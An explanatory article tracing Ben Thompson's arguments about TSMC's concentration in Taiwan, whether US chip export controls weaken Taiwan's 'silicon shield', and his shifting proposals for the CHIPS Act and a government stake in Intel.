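# Ben Thompson on TSMC, Taiwan risk and US semiconductor industrial policy

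## Who is Ben Thompson, and why does he say the United States depends on TSMC?

Ben Thompson is an American technology business analyst who writes Stratechery, a newsletter he started in 2013. He often writes about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, including Apple's phone processors and the AI chips of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC keeps its research and most of its factories in Taiwan, an island that China claims. Thompson argues that the United States now relies on those factories for almost everything that contains a processor, that a war could destroy them, and that the market will not correct this dependence on its own.

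Thompson worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, before Stratechery became his full-time job in 2014. Each week he publishes one free article and three updates for paying subscribers, who provide most of his income. Thompson states in *About* that he holds no individual stocks in companies he writes about and takes no consulting or speaking work from them.

Thompson moved to Taiwan in 2003 and lived there, with breaks, until he moved to the United States on August 1, 2025. In Stratechery's *A Personal Update and Vacation Break* (2025), he said the main reason was his children's education, that security was not the key driver, and that he was keeping a home in Taiwan. By November 2026 he was writing from Wisconsin, according to his remarks about campaign advertisements there on the Stratechery front page that carried Thompson and Sharp's weekly digest, *2026.46*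 (2026). Five months before the move, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he wrote that he would "tread gingerly" in discussing Taiwan's future, not least because he had lived in Taipei off and on for over two decades. So he knows Taiwan better than most American commentators on chips, and he has a personal interest in its safety.

### Fabs, foundries and the two edges

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines in a factory called a fab use light to print circuits onto the wafer. An integrated manufacturer, as Intel was for most of its history, designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs chips but pays a foundry to make them. TSMC is the largest foundry.

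Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process, and its name usually includes a figure in nanometers that shrinks with each generation. Smartphones and AI need chips made with the newest processes, known as the leading edge. Cars, refrigerators and stereos mostly use chips made with older, cheaper processes, known as the trailing edge.

Thompson explained in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint* (2026) that nearly the whole cost of running a fab is depreciation, the yearly charge for money already spent on building it, and much of his case follows from this. A half-empty new fab loses money quickly, while an old fab that has paid for itself earns profit on almost everything it sells.

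### How TSMC overtook Intel

Morris Chang, then a long-time executive at Texas Instruments, estimated that starting a chip company in the 1980s cost $50 million to $100 million, mostly for manufacturing. A designer without that money could try to buy capacity from Intel, Texas Instruments or Motorola, but these were unreliable suppliers and also competitors. Stratechery's *Chips and Geopolitics* (2020) describes how Chang responded when Taiwan asked him for a plan to create a semiconductor industry. He judged that the island had very little strength in research, circuit design, marketing or intellectual property, but some potential in making wafers. A company that only made chips for other companies could build on that potential without needing the other skills.

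When Chang founded TSMC in 1987, such a company had no obvious customers, because chip companies owned their own fabs. He was counting on designers he had met at work who wanted to start their own firms but could not raise the money for a fab. TSMC did find customers. Nvidia started in 1993 with $20 million and never owned a fab. Thompson concedes in a footnote that another manufacturer, SGS-Thomson, made Nvidia's first chips, so TSMC was not strictly necessary to its founding. Qualcomm gave up manufacturing in 2001, and Apple began designing its own chips about a decade later without building a fab.

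Thompson explains why this worked using a distinction between integrated and modular industries that the business scholar Clayton Christensen drew in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). While a product is not yet good enough for its buyers, a company that makes all the important parts itself has the advantage, because it can tune them to one another. Once the product is more than good enough, buyers start paying for speed, convenience and customization, and specialists who each supply one part can win. Intel's processors were in the first stage for decades, and each new one made computers so much faster that integration was very profitable. TSMC opened up the second stage, in which specialists could compete.

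Christensen's distinction explains why TSMC exists better than it explains why TSMC leads. A modular supplier is supposed to give up some performance in return for flexibility, but TSMC ended up ahead on both. Thompson attributes this mainly to volume. Leading-edge fabs once cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now cost tens of billions, which a manufacturer can recover only by spreading it over a vast number of chips. Smartphones created the demand for that many chips. According to Stratechery's *Intel's Death and Potential Revival* (2024), Apple would buy out the first year of each new TSMC process, which gave TSMC the confidence to keep investing. Intel, by contrast, had missed the iPhone and never broke into Android phones.

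The other cause is a choice of machines, which Stratechery's *Chips and China* (2022) describes. TSMC had worked for years with ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines that the big chip companies had at first ignored. In 2012 both TSMC and Intel invested in ASML's riskiest project, extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which draws finer lines with light of a much shorter wavelength. Intel invested far more, paying $3.1 billion for 15% of ASML and $1 billion for research, while TSMC paid $1.03 billion for 5% and $345 million for research. Then Intel decided it could do without EUV for another generation or two. It planned to expose each wafer four times on older equipment, because reusing that equipment promised high margins. Such complicated methods suited TSMC badly because it made smaller lots of many different chips, and it had Apple waiting to pay for the fastest chips available.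 By 2020 TSMC was using EUV for the critical layers of its 5-nanometer chips. Intel failed for years to ship its 10-nanometer generation, and by 2022 it had become a TSMC customer.

Thompson had proposed another course for Intel in May 2013, within a month of launching Stratechery. In *The Intel Opportunity*, he wrote that only four companies could make the chips in mobile devices, and that Intel was the most advanced of them by a significant margin. He argued that Intel's new chief executive should commit the company to making chips designed by other companies. Intel would keep its own x86 processors, the family used in most PCs and servers, but they would eventually stop being its primary business. He warned that investors would hate a move from high margins to low ones.

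Intel did not take the advice, and for eight years its shares rose on sales of server chips to cloud companies. In Stratechery's *U.S. Intel* (2025), Thompson admitted that anyone who had sold Intel stock because of his 2013 article "would have lost their shirt", and he called the prediction correct but "un-investable". His best evidence that it was correct is that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, made the same argument about volume to investors in 2025. Tan said that Intel's own products could justify the cost of its processes up to 18A, but that the next one, 14A, would also need a meaningful outside customer.

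Intel might not have succeeded as a foundry even if it had listened to Thompson. Nvidia used TSMC and Samsung even when Intel had the best process in the world, so leading in technology was not enough to win customers. Thompson had grown more doubtful by the time he wrote Stratechery's *Intel Problems* (2021). He argued that designing chips earns higher margins than making them for others, so an Intel that did both would always put its own designs first. He also called the 2013 headline too optimistic, since Intel was already in serious trouble by then. Thompson's colleague Andrew Sharp wrote in November 2026 that Intel's foundry dreams "continue to flounder".

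### The military planner's problem

In 2020, Thompson turned from business strategy to security in *Chips and Geopolitics*, where he asks the reader to look at a map as a US military planner would. Taiwan, home of TSMC, lies just off the Chinese coast. South Korea, home of Samsung, the other maker of the most advanced chips, is just as close. The United States had advanced fabs in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, but they belonged to Intel, which used them for its own products. Nearly all modern equipment, including military equipment, contains processors, and some of those processors need the newest process. The planner must therefore assume that in a war with China, the only suitable factories would be within easy reach of Chinese missiles.

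Thompson's argument does not depend on war being likely. He has doubted that it is, and when he left Taiwan in 2025 he still called conflict neither imminent nor inevitable. But a planner's job is to prepare for events that nobody expects. That makes the argument hard to refute, though it also leaves open how much the United States should pay to guard against a remote danger.

In the same essay, Thompson set aside less demanding chips because old fabs in the United States and the rest of the world could make them. Two years later, he came close to the opposite view in *Chips and China*, arguing that if a war destroyed TSMC, simple chips might be harder to replace than advanced ones. He estimated that Intel was three to five years behind on the leading edge, a serious but finite gap. The United States had very little trailing-edge manufacturing. In 2019, its share of manufacturing was 9% for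 chips above 45 nanometers and 6% for those between 28 and 45.

The reason is depreciation. TSMC built its Fab 2 in 1990 and was still running it in 2022, along with six other fabs more than 20 years old. A company that puts a basic chip into a car or an appliance usually wants the same chip for as long as it sells the product, so the old fabs keep their customers. Because these fabs paid for themselves long ago, TSMC can profit at prices at which a newcomer would lose money, since the newcomer would have to recover the cost of a new building and machines from chips that sell for very little. Intel had no outside customers for old chips, so it sold its old equipment or reused it for new products instead of building up a stock of old fabs. Thompson wrote in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in early 2025 that while TSMC stays in business, nobody has any economic reason to add trailing-edge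 capacity.

That claim is too strong, and Thompson himself reports exceptions. China was building trailing-edge fabs quickly, for strategic reasons and to learn the trade. He estimated that its share of chips above 45 nanometers had risen from 23% in 2019 to probably over 35% in 2022. TSMC has also built new trailing-edge fabs in Japan, according to the list of his updates on Stratechery's *TSMC* page. The claim does hold for an unsubsidized company seeking a profit in the United States, which is the case he cares about. These chips are not difficult to make, so the obstacle is money, which a government can supply.

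The usual example is the pandemic, when carmakers canceled their chip orders, demand came back, and assembly lines stood idle because they lacked very cheap parts. This shows how much depends on basic chips, but it is weaker evidence that the United States has too few fabs. In his summary of an earlier update, Thompson blamed the shortage more on the auto industry's failure to understand chips than on a lack of American capacity.

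### How much Arizona changes

In May 2020, TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, a $12 billion plant that would make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5-nanometer process, starting in 2024. That would have been 240,000 wafers a year, about 2% of the more than 12 million TSMC had made the year before. TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan, built for the same process, had a target of 100,000 a month. Thompson still thought the pessimists were wrong. He argued that any sensible company would start small so far from home, with a process it had already mastered. Taiwan's government owns a large stake in TSMC and wanted to keep the company's best technology on the island, so he gave more weight to the fact that Taiwan had allowed the project at all.

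By 2024 TSMC had expanded its plan to three Arizona fabs and committed $65 billion to them. In March 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, appeared with President Trump and promised another $100 billion for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center (Nusca, 2025). Packaging turns a finished piece of silicon into a part that can go on a circuit board. Thompson noted in 2021 that this work had long since moved overseas in search of cheap labor. If wafers made in Arizona still have to cross the Pacific for packaging, they are of little use to a country cut off from Asia.

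Thompson was unimpressed by TSMC's 2025 announcement of a $100 billion investment. In his summary on Stratechery's *Trade* page, he wrote that "without dates and processes" it was safe to assume that Taiwan was keeping its silicon shield, the protection it is supposed to get from other countries' need for its chips. Lapedus noticed the same omissions in *5 Questions About TSMC's $100B Investment*, though he guessed that TSMC would speed up its second and third Arizona fabs.

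Those earlier fabs had a schedule, and it supports Thompson's suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC expands investments in the U.S. to $165 billion with new fabs* reported that the first was already in mass production with the N5 and N4 processes, the second was due in 2028 with N3, and the third was due by 2030 with N2 and A16. TSMC was shipping 3-nanometer (N3) chips from Taiwan in the fall of 2022, so Arizona would get that process about six years later. The planned delay for the original 5-nanometer fab was four years.

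According to the website Live in the Future, Wei pledged another $100 billion on TSMC's second-quarter earnings call in 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion and twelve fabs, with a target of 100,000 wafers a month for the Arizona cluster. That target is five times the 2020 plan, but no more than TSMC's target for Fab 18 alone when it broke ground there in 2018. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan.

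Wafer counts also don't capture what Thompson regards as the harder problem, which is that the operations that truly matter are tied to Taiwan. For that reason he called TSMC's American fabs "much less of a hedge against Chinese invasion than you might think", as quoted in International Intrigue's *The US is trying to develop a domestic chip industry*. By August 2025, his test was whether TSMC's American organization could carry on without its headquarters and engineers in Taiwan. There has been some progress. The writer Dan Wang visited Arizona for an October 2026 *New York Times* essay, quoted in Six Colors' *TSMC factories rise in the Arizona desert* (2026), and found Taiwanese engineers training American workers and enjoying life in the Sun Belt, though he wondered how long it could last.

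## Does cutting China off from TSMC make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

Until American fabs can replace the ones in Taiwan, the United States depends on China choosing not to attack the island. Thompson thinks China has had two practical reasons for restraint. It needs TSMC's chips, which a war would almost certainly cut off, and its military position improves each year it waits. He argues that US chip controls, which limit selling advanced chips to China and making them for Chinese companies, weaken both reasons.

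### How the argument developed

Thompson began with a narrower point about industry. In 2018 the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from American components. He predicted that China would respond by investing much more in the high-precision parts it had been content to buy from the United States, Taiwan and Japan.

Two years later, the Trump administration barred the Chinese technology company Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC. In an update that ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* dates to May 2020, Thompson called TSMC and the rest of Taiwan's manufacturing base a significant deterrent to war, because both China and the United States needed those factories and a hot war would destroy at least some of them. Cutting China off from TSMC would give China less to lose, which would weaken the silicon shield protecting Taiwan.

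Thompson did not yet conclude that the United States should sell China whatever it wanted. When the Biden administration imposed broad limits on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, he wrote in a summary on Stratechery's *TSMC* page that the policy made "logical sense" even though it left the status quo more fragile. His *SMIC* page lists an October 2023 article on the key to making the chip ban succeed, and a January 2025 update in which he thought the motive for a further round of limits was sensible but the second-order effects were worrisome.

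By late February Thompson wanted to end the ban. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he compared what China and the United States would each lose if TSMC were lost. China was learning to make do with Huawei's Ascend AI chips, made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, and with models from companies such as DeepSeek that got a lot out of limited hardware. The American AI industry was still completely dependent on TSMC. Years of controls had reduced China's stake in Taiwan, leaving the United States with more to lose.

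In the same article, Thompson says he thinks China has held off attacking Taiwan partly because waiting strengthens its position. Its forces have overtaken Taiwan's, it dominates manufacturing, and closer ties with Russia have given it overland supplies of oil and food. American military AI could reverse this trend. If the United States were about to build AI that could decide a war, and China could not, waiting would leave China worse off, and the chips behind the American advantage would be coming from Taiwan.

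Thompson made this argument most sharply in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, in January 2026, while answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had said at Davos that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied that the United States once had nuclear weapons when nobody else did, and that perhaps Amodei wanted the same position in AI. But AI, he argued, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he wrote, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board".

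Hitting a few known buildings with missiles is far easier than landing an army, so China could act on this motive even if it had no hope of holding the island. Thompson had already suggested in 2022 that TSMC's older, simpler chips added to its value as a target.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Made-up numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose China attacks if the value of taking Taiwan plus the value of denying the United States chips exceeds the harm China would suffer from war plus the harm from losing chips itself. Taking Taiwan is worth 50 in every case.

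| Situation | Value of denial | China's loss of chips | Cost of war | Gains against costs | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China needs TSMC, and denial is worth little | 20 | 60 | 100 | 70 against 160 | Waits |
| Only the value of denial rises | 80 | 60 | 100 | 130 against 160 | Waits |
| Only China's need for TSMC falls | 20 | 20 | 100 | 70 against 120 | Waits |
| Both change | 80 | 20 | 100 | 130 against 120 | Attacks |
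| Both change, but war costs more | 80 | 20 | 200 | 130 against 220 | Waits |

China still waits if only one of these changes happens. Thompson fears that both will happen together, and he thinks chip controls cause that. But if China would lose 200 from a war, it waits even with both changes. So his argument holds only if chips matter a lot to China compared with the other harms of a war, including lost lives, lost trade and the chance of defeat.

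With a missile strike, China would give up the 50 for taking Taiwan but avoid the losses of an invasion. With denial worth 80 and its own loss at 20, a strike would leave China better off if all the other harm it suffered came to less than 60. That harm would include American retaliation, and possibly the full war that China had meant to avoid, so it could easily be higher.

### What Thompson would change

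Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and have TSMC make their own designs, including Huawei's. He would also close loopholes in the limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, so that SMIC and other Chinese foundries fell further behind. China could then easily buy advanced chips but would struggle to make them, so it would again have a lot to lose by attacking Taiwan. Thompson suggested that the United States could offer access to chips as part of a broader agreement.

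He expects Huawei would keep using SMIC but send it less work and feel less urgency about it. Nvidia sales would also serve a commercial purpose, because ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have less reason to help Huawei build an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, if they could buy the best chips.

Thompson wrote that he found some of his own proposals distasteful, against his principles or "downright dangerous". He said selling the chips would "without question" unleash Chinese AI. Tighter equipment controls would raise the risk that China develops its own equipment makers, and would leave Western ones with new competitors and less money for research. He accepted these drawbacks to gain time for the United States to build up its own chipmaking, for which the same article made separate proposals.

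### How much does China still rely on TSMC?

ICLE, a law and economics research center, describes two ways controls could weaken the shield. If Chinese companies cannot buy TSMC's chips, they lose nothing if a war destroys TSMC. Controls also encourage China to build its own advanced fabs, and once it has them, the United States may be unable to make it dependent on TSMC again. That possibility supports Thompson's diagnosis, but it also means his remedy might fail, because reopening TSMC to China would work only while China still wanted TSMC's chips.

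China's own chip production cannot yet replace TSMC. ICLE cites the analyst Gregory Allen's estimate that export controls held SMIC's 7-nanometer output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, argued that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

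China also gets TSMC's chips despite the rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Part of the evidence is public. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap could be innocent, since China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are harder to explain innocently, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an implied average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. SemiAnalysis sells data on this trade and relies partly on private sources, so its total is less certain than its finding that restricted chips reach China.

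China would still lose a good deal if TSMC were destroyed. Smuggling preserves some of the Chinese dependence on TSMC that Thompson wants, so the controls have probably weakened deterrence less than the written rules suggest. Stricter enforcement would reduce that dependence and make his worry about an attack more serious.

### The case against selling

Amodei's case for denying China chips depends on powerful AI arriving soon. According to ICLE, he expected it by 2026 or 2027 and thought it would give large military advantages to whichever country had it, so even a short period of denial could matter enormously. China might copy the models, but it would need vast numbers of chips to run them across an economy or an army. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money.

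ICLE presents Thompson as taking the longer view, in which China has a decade or more to build its own industry and controls only speed that up. This fits his general skepticism about controls but not the deterrence argument, which gets stronger if powerful AI is close, because an American lead that could decide a war would give China a reason to strike. Thompson and Amodei could therefore agree about the pace of AI and still disagree about how China would react to falling behind.

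Thompson's reply, however, does not account for the chips already in American data centers, which would keep running even if TSMC were destroyed and the supply of new chips stopped. China would still be short of chips and have no quick way to catch up. A strike might slow the growth of the American lead without removing it, which would be a small gain for risking a war.

The chips would also have military value for China. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom ICLE quotes, argues that the military gains from AI come from using trained models, which takes a lot of computing power. If better AI made China more confident of winning, China would expect to lose less in a war, and Thompson's policy could make an attack more likely. Chips also last for years, so China could stockpile them before attacking. Thompson answers that DeepSeek's success casts doubt on whether the United States can shut China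 out of AI, and that succeeding would itself be dangerous. Neither point shows how much the best Nvidia chips would add to Chinese military power. Without some estimate of that, it is hard to know whether his policy would make Taiwan safer.

Beijing may also decide about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. It claimed the island for decades before TSMC existed, and did not invade during years when there was no silicon shield. Thompson himself lists military strength, trade and the credibility of threats as factors alongside TSMC. In March 2026, more than three years after the broad chip controls began, Sharp mentioned that the US intelligence community had softened its assessment of the threat to Taiwan. Other things had also changed, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the controls were pushing China toward war.

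A short forum comment in *alesziegler's quick takes* reaches Thompson's conclusion for reasons that do not depend on TSMC. It argues that chip controls deny China an important benefit of good standing in the international community, so China has less to lose by becoming a pariah and less reason to avoid military aggression.

Equipment controls are the most awkward part of the policy, because Thompson's reasoning about chips also applies to the machines that make them. In January 2025, in a passage that ICLE quotes, he warned that the bans were sowing "the seeds for competition" in both chips and chipmaking equipment, where the United States was dominant. Four weeks later he proposed tightening the equipment limits anyway. One defense is that Chinese companies that could buy good chips would have less use for Chinese-made machines, but a Chinese government that feared another cutoff would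 presumably keep paying for them.

Enforcement also requires help from the Netherlands and Japan, and 29% of ASML's sales in 2023 went to customers in China. Thompson's plan relies on SMIC being stuck near 7 nanometers until a Chinese supplier develops extreme ultraviolet lithography. *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026), a polemical newsletter essay, asserts that China is already building its own chipmaking machine. If such a machine works at scale, tighter equipment controls will no longer keep China dependent on Taiwan.

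Within days of the February article, Thompson published a follow-up acknowledging that he might be wrong. Its summary on Stratechery's *Trade* page reads "Ending the chip ban might be a mistake", then adds the hope that people who wanted more controls would realize they could be wrong too. His colleague Rangoola called the February article's case compelling in the weekly roundup, *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*. In January 2026 Thompson restated the whole policy without the caveat.

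### Where US controls stand in late 2026

Since February 2025, Washington has gone back and forth on selling chips to China. That spring it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Thompson wrote that it appeared Nvidia would never again be allowed to sell AI accelerators there, but President Trump dropped the ban within months. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded him by arguing that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips. By January 2026 the administration was moving to allow sales of the stronger H200, which Thompson called a good thing.

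Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, nominally over affairs, including one with a buyer whom some accused of spying for China. Thompson (2026), in *Obituaries*, argued that the true cause was Huang's long fight against chip controls. Powerful people had come to regard Nvidia as a defense contractor, and Huang never adjusted. When the first controls restricted chips by connection speed, Nvidia at once released the A800 for China, an A100 with a third of its connections disabled. Thompson wrote that the company had followed the letter of the rules and "never the spirit". In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted, Thompson also pointed out that the spying allegation came from national security circles that strongly opposed Huang's position on China.

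So Thompson faulted Nvidia's conduct while sharing much of Huang's view on sales. Sharp was harsher, writing in his and Thompson's digest that Huang had spent four years substituting his own judgment for the government's. On November 18, Thompson (2026) wrote in *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition* that Huang "probably isn't coming back". Nvidia reinstated Huang five days later, after Trump called the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, took the reinstatement as a sign that Nvidia would go back to selling China as many chips as it could.

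In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had tightened the controls with a new rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply controlled chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule also restores license requirements for shipments to China and many other countries, and adds them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with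 an exclusion for US-headquartered buyers.

The rule also affects TSMC directly, because a foundry must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is a controlled data center chip, and it now has fewer ways to show otherwise. This is nearly the opposite of letting Huawei back in. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps another rule on hold until January 10, 2027. That rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

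US policy is closer to Thompson's position on equipment. Morrison Foerster describes a trend since October 2022 toward broader limits on both chips and chipmaking technology, and none of the changes it lists in the November rule loosens the equipment limits. Nanos and colleagues say more legislation is coming. They also cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which would close some routes by which TSMC's chips still reach China.

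Thompson expects China's need for TSMC to shrink eventually in any case. In *AI on the Ballot*, written just after the November 2026 midterm elections, he noted that China lacks leading-edge chips but has plenty of electricity, and can partly make up for this by running larger numbers of weaker chips. He wrote that China would master leading-edge chips "in the fullness of time". If so, selling it TSMC's chips now could protect Taiwan for some years, but not permanently.

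## Why did Thompson back the CHIPS Act and a government stake in Intel?

Thompson wanted to keep China dependent on TSMC for long enough that the United States could rebuild its own chipmaking. He has looked mainly to Intel for leading-edge chips, as the only American company that both develops the newest processes and runs fabs for them. Since 2021 he has proposed breaking Intel up, guaranteeing its sales and making the government a shareholder. He changed his mind about the means several times, but he kept returning to the problem that a new fab loses money without customers, and TSMC already has them.

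### A breakup, or something close to it

In January 2021, in Stratechery's *Intel Problems*, Thompson argued that Intel should spin off its fabs, because it would otherwise keep favoring its own designs over those of outside customers. Designing chips earned higher margins than making them. Nvidia, a designer, kept 60% to 65% of its revenue after production costs, while TSMC, a manufacturer, kept about 50%. As long as Intel's two businesses stayed together, rivals that used its fabs would also have to show their designs to a competitor. A separate manufacturer would need those rivals' business to survive.

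Thompson opposed subsidizing Intel as it stood, because the company did not make what the country needed and "money for nothing" would not fix its management. He wanted the government to promise to buy set quantities of American-made chips at set prices for each manufacturing process. Any manufacturer could compete for those orders, including TSMC and GlobalFoundries, the former manufacturing arm of Intel's rival AMD.

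Two months later Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, announced a plan that kept the company whole. Intel would make its own chips but outsource some to TSMC, and it would open a foundry business. Thompson was delighted. Pixel Envy's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger’s New Strategy* quotes him calling the reorganization "not a split, but close". But he also thought Gelsinger's campaign for subsidies gave TSMC and Samsung too little credit, according to a summary on Stratechery's *Intel* page.

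By January 2022, in Stratechery's *The Intel Split*, Thompson had come to see outsourcing to TSMC as central to the plan. Intel's engineers had long used their own design software, tuned to Intel's fabs, which made it hard for other companies to bring designs there. Working with TSMC would force the engineers to adopt the industry's standard tools. Intel's fabs, no longer guaranteed Intel's best processors, would have to compete for them. But every chip Intel sent to TSMC took volume from Intel's own fabs and gave it to the company Intel was trying to catch.

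### Why he supported a law he thought flawed

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in July 2022. It provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to subsidize fabs, of which only $2 billion was for older kinds of chips. It also created a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing.

According to a summary on Stratechery's *TSMC* page, Thompson thought at the time that the CHIPS Act was flawed in both premise and implementation but worth passing for geopolitical reasons. Stratechery's *Political Chips* explains those reasons. Ordinary commerce keeps concentrating production in Taiwan because volume pays for each new process. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm were benefiting from this and did not need help. Intel was the only company through which the government could counter the concentration, so Thompson thought the law should favor it. He also welcomed a clause that limited how much recipients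 could invest in China.

In 2021, Thompson had said that subsidizing Intel made no sense. He changed his mind mostly because of Gelsinger's foundry plan, which meant Intel was now at least trying to make chips for everyone. He still didn't trust Intel to direct the policy, and thought it "shouldn't be calling the shots" because it needed the money more than ever.

### Paying for customers instead of buildings

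In Stratechery's *Intel's Humbling*, published in 2024, Thompson still thought Gelsinger was doing what Intel had needed a decade earlier, and that he appeared to be delivering the five new processes in four years that he had promised. But that September, Thompson wrote in *Intel Honesty* that Gelsinger's fatal flaw was that "he still believes in Intel, and I no longer do".

Intel employed 124,800 people at the end of 2023, more than TSMC and AMD combined. It had not run any of its new processes at real scale, and its first attempt to do so had destroyed its margins. No large customer had committed to 18A, the process meant to restore Intel's lead, and TSMC was making the main parts of Intel's most competitive laptop chip. Thompson concluded that there was "no market-based reason for Intel Foundry to exist", since Apple, Nvidia and AMD were happy with TSMC and Intel's own designers would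 be better off there too.

Thompson argued that if the US wanted Intel's foundry for national security, it had to pay for it. He again proposed purchase guarantees, this time "on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade, several times the size of the whole CHIPS Act.

A hypothetical example shows why Thompson preferred government orders for chips to construction grants. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, its owner writes that off over five years, and it can make 400,000 wafers a year. The construction cost per wafer is $10,000 when the fab runs full and $40,000 when it runs a quarter full. A grant for half the construction cost would lower the $40,000 to $20,000, while orders that filled the fab would lower it to $10,000 without a grant. The government would also pay only for finished chips, so the manufacturer would have to make the process work.

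This plan is difficult to carry out because foundries make chips to a particular customer's design, not generic 3-nanometer processors, and the government has few designs of its own that would fill a fab. Thompson's later proposals addressed this problem by subsidizing private buyers.

In December 2024 Intel's board fired Gelsinger and said it would put the company's products at the center of its strategy. Thompson thought this was backwards. In Stratechery's *Intel’s Death and Potential Revival*, he proposed selling the product group and funding an independent foundry, with price support for AI companies that designed chips to be made there. Intel's fabs had once relied on PC and server software that ran only on x86 processors. AI companies that tied their software closely to American-made chips might support the foundry in the same way. He admitted the idea was "pretty fuzzy".

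Thompson reported an objection Gelsinger had already raised to splitting up Intel. After AMD spun off GlobalFoundries, AMD struggled until it could get out of its purchase agreements and move to TSMC, and GlobalFoundries then gave up on leading-edge manufacturing. A foundry separated from Intel's processor business would lose its only large source of orders, and forcing that business to keep buying from the foundry would repeat AMD's experience.

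### The plan of February 2025

Thompson accepted that risk when he set out his fullest plan, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. The government would arrange for Broadcom or Qualcomm, two American chip designers, to take Intel's x86 business at a nominal price. In return, the buyer would guarantee Intel Foundry orders for Intel's processors and a large share of the buyer's own existing chips.

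The government would also offer to subsidize Nvidia chips made at Intel, at a cost of billions of dollars. Thompson expected Nvidia to refuse because changing foundries was risky. In that case, he thought the government should place a massive order for Gaudi, Intel's own AI chip, and build data centers where companies could use the chips free if they made their work open source. But TSMC manufactured Gaudi, as *Intel Honesty* had pointed out, so the order would have done nothing for Intel's fabs until Intel moved the design to one of its own processes.

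Thompson proposed subsidizing startups that built chips at Intel, provided they published the basic circuit blocks they developed. Other designers could reuse those blocks, which would reduce the advantage TSMC gets from having a large library ready for its customers. He also proposed protecting AI models trained on US-made chips from copyright claims if their developers released the training data.

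Thompson wanted plain subsidies for building trailing-edge fabs, which he called a textbook case for subsidies. This broadly fits his views on demand, since carmakers and appliance makers would buy the chips if the price were low enough.

The Trump administration was reportedly considering a quicker option, in which TSMC would take a stake in Intel's fabs and run them. Thompson did not think one foundry could take over another. TSMC and Intel use different transistor dimensions and layouts, tune their chemicals to their own processes, and set up equipment for particular production lines. At best, TSMC could rebuild the fabs using much of the same machinery. Even then, its research and newest processes would stay in Taiwan.

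TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing an interview with Thompson, reported that by July he no longer saw splitting Intel as a clear solution, because its fabs needed Intel's own volume.

### The government becomes a shareholder

That same month Lip-Bu Tan, who had succeeded Gelsinger, warned investors that 14A would need an outside customer and said he would invest only when he was confident of the returns. This was sensible financial discipline, but it made the customer harder to find, because adapting a chip to a foundry's process takes years and a lot of money, and a designer that did so for Intel could lose that investment if Intel quit manufacturing.

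In Stratechery's *U.S. Intel*, Thompson described Intel's position as a catch-22. If chip designers expected Intel to stay in manufacturing, some would place orders, and those orders would let it stay. If they expected it to quit, they would go to TSMC, and Intel would have to quit. Intel could not resolve this by promising to stay, because everyone could see that quitting was its easiest option. After some painful write-offs, it would become a TSMC customer with much higher margins.

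On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million new shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. The government used money it had already awarded, with $5.7 billion coming from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program to make chips for the military. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

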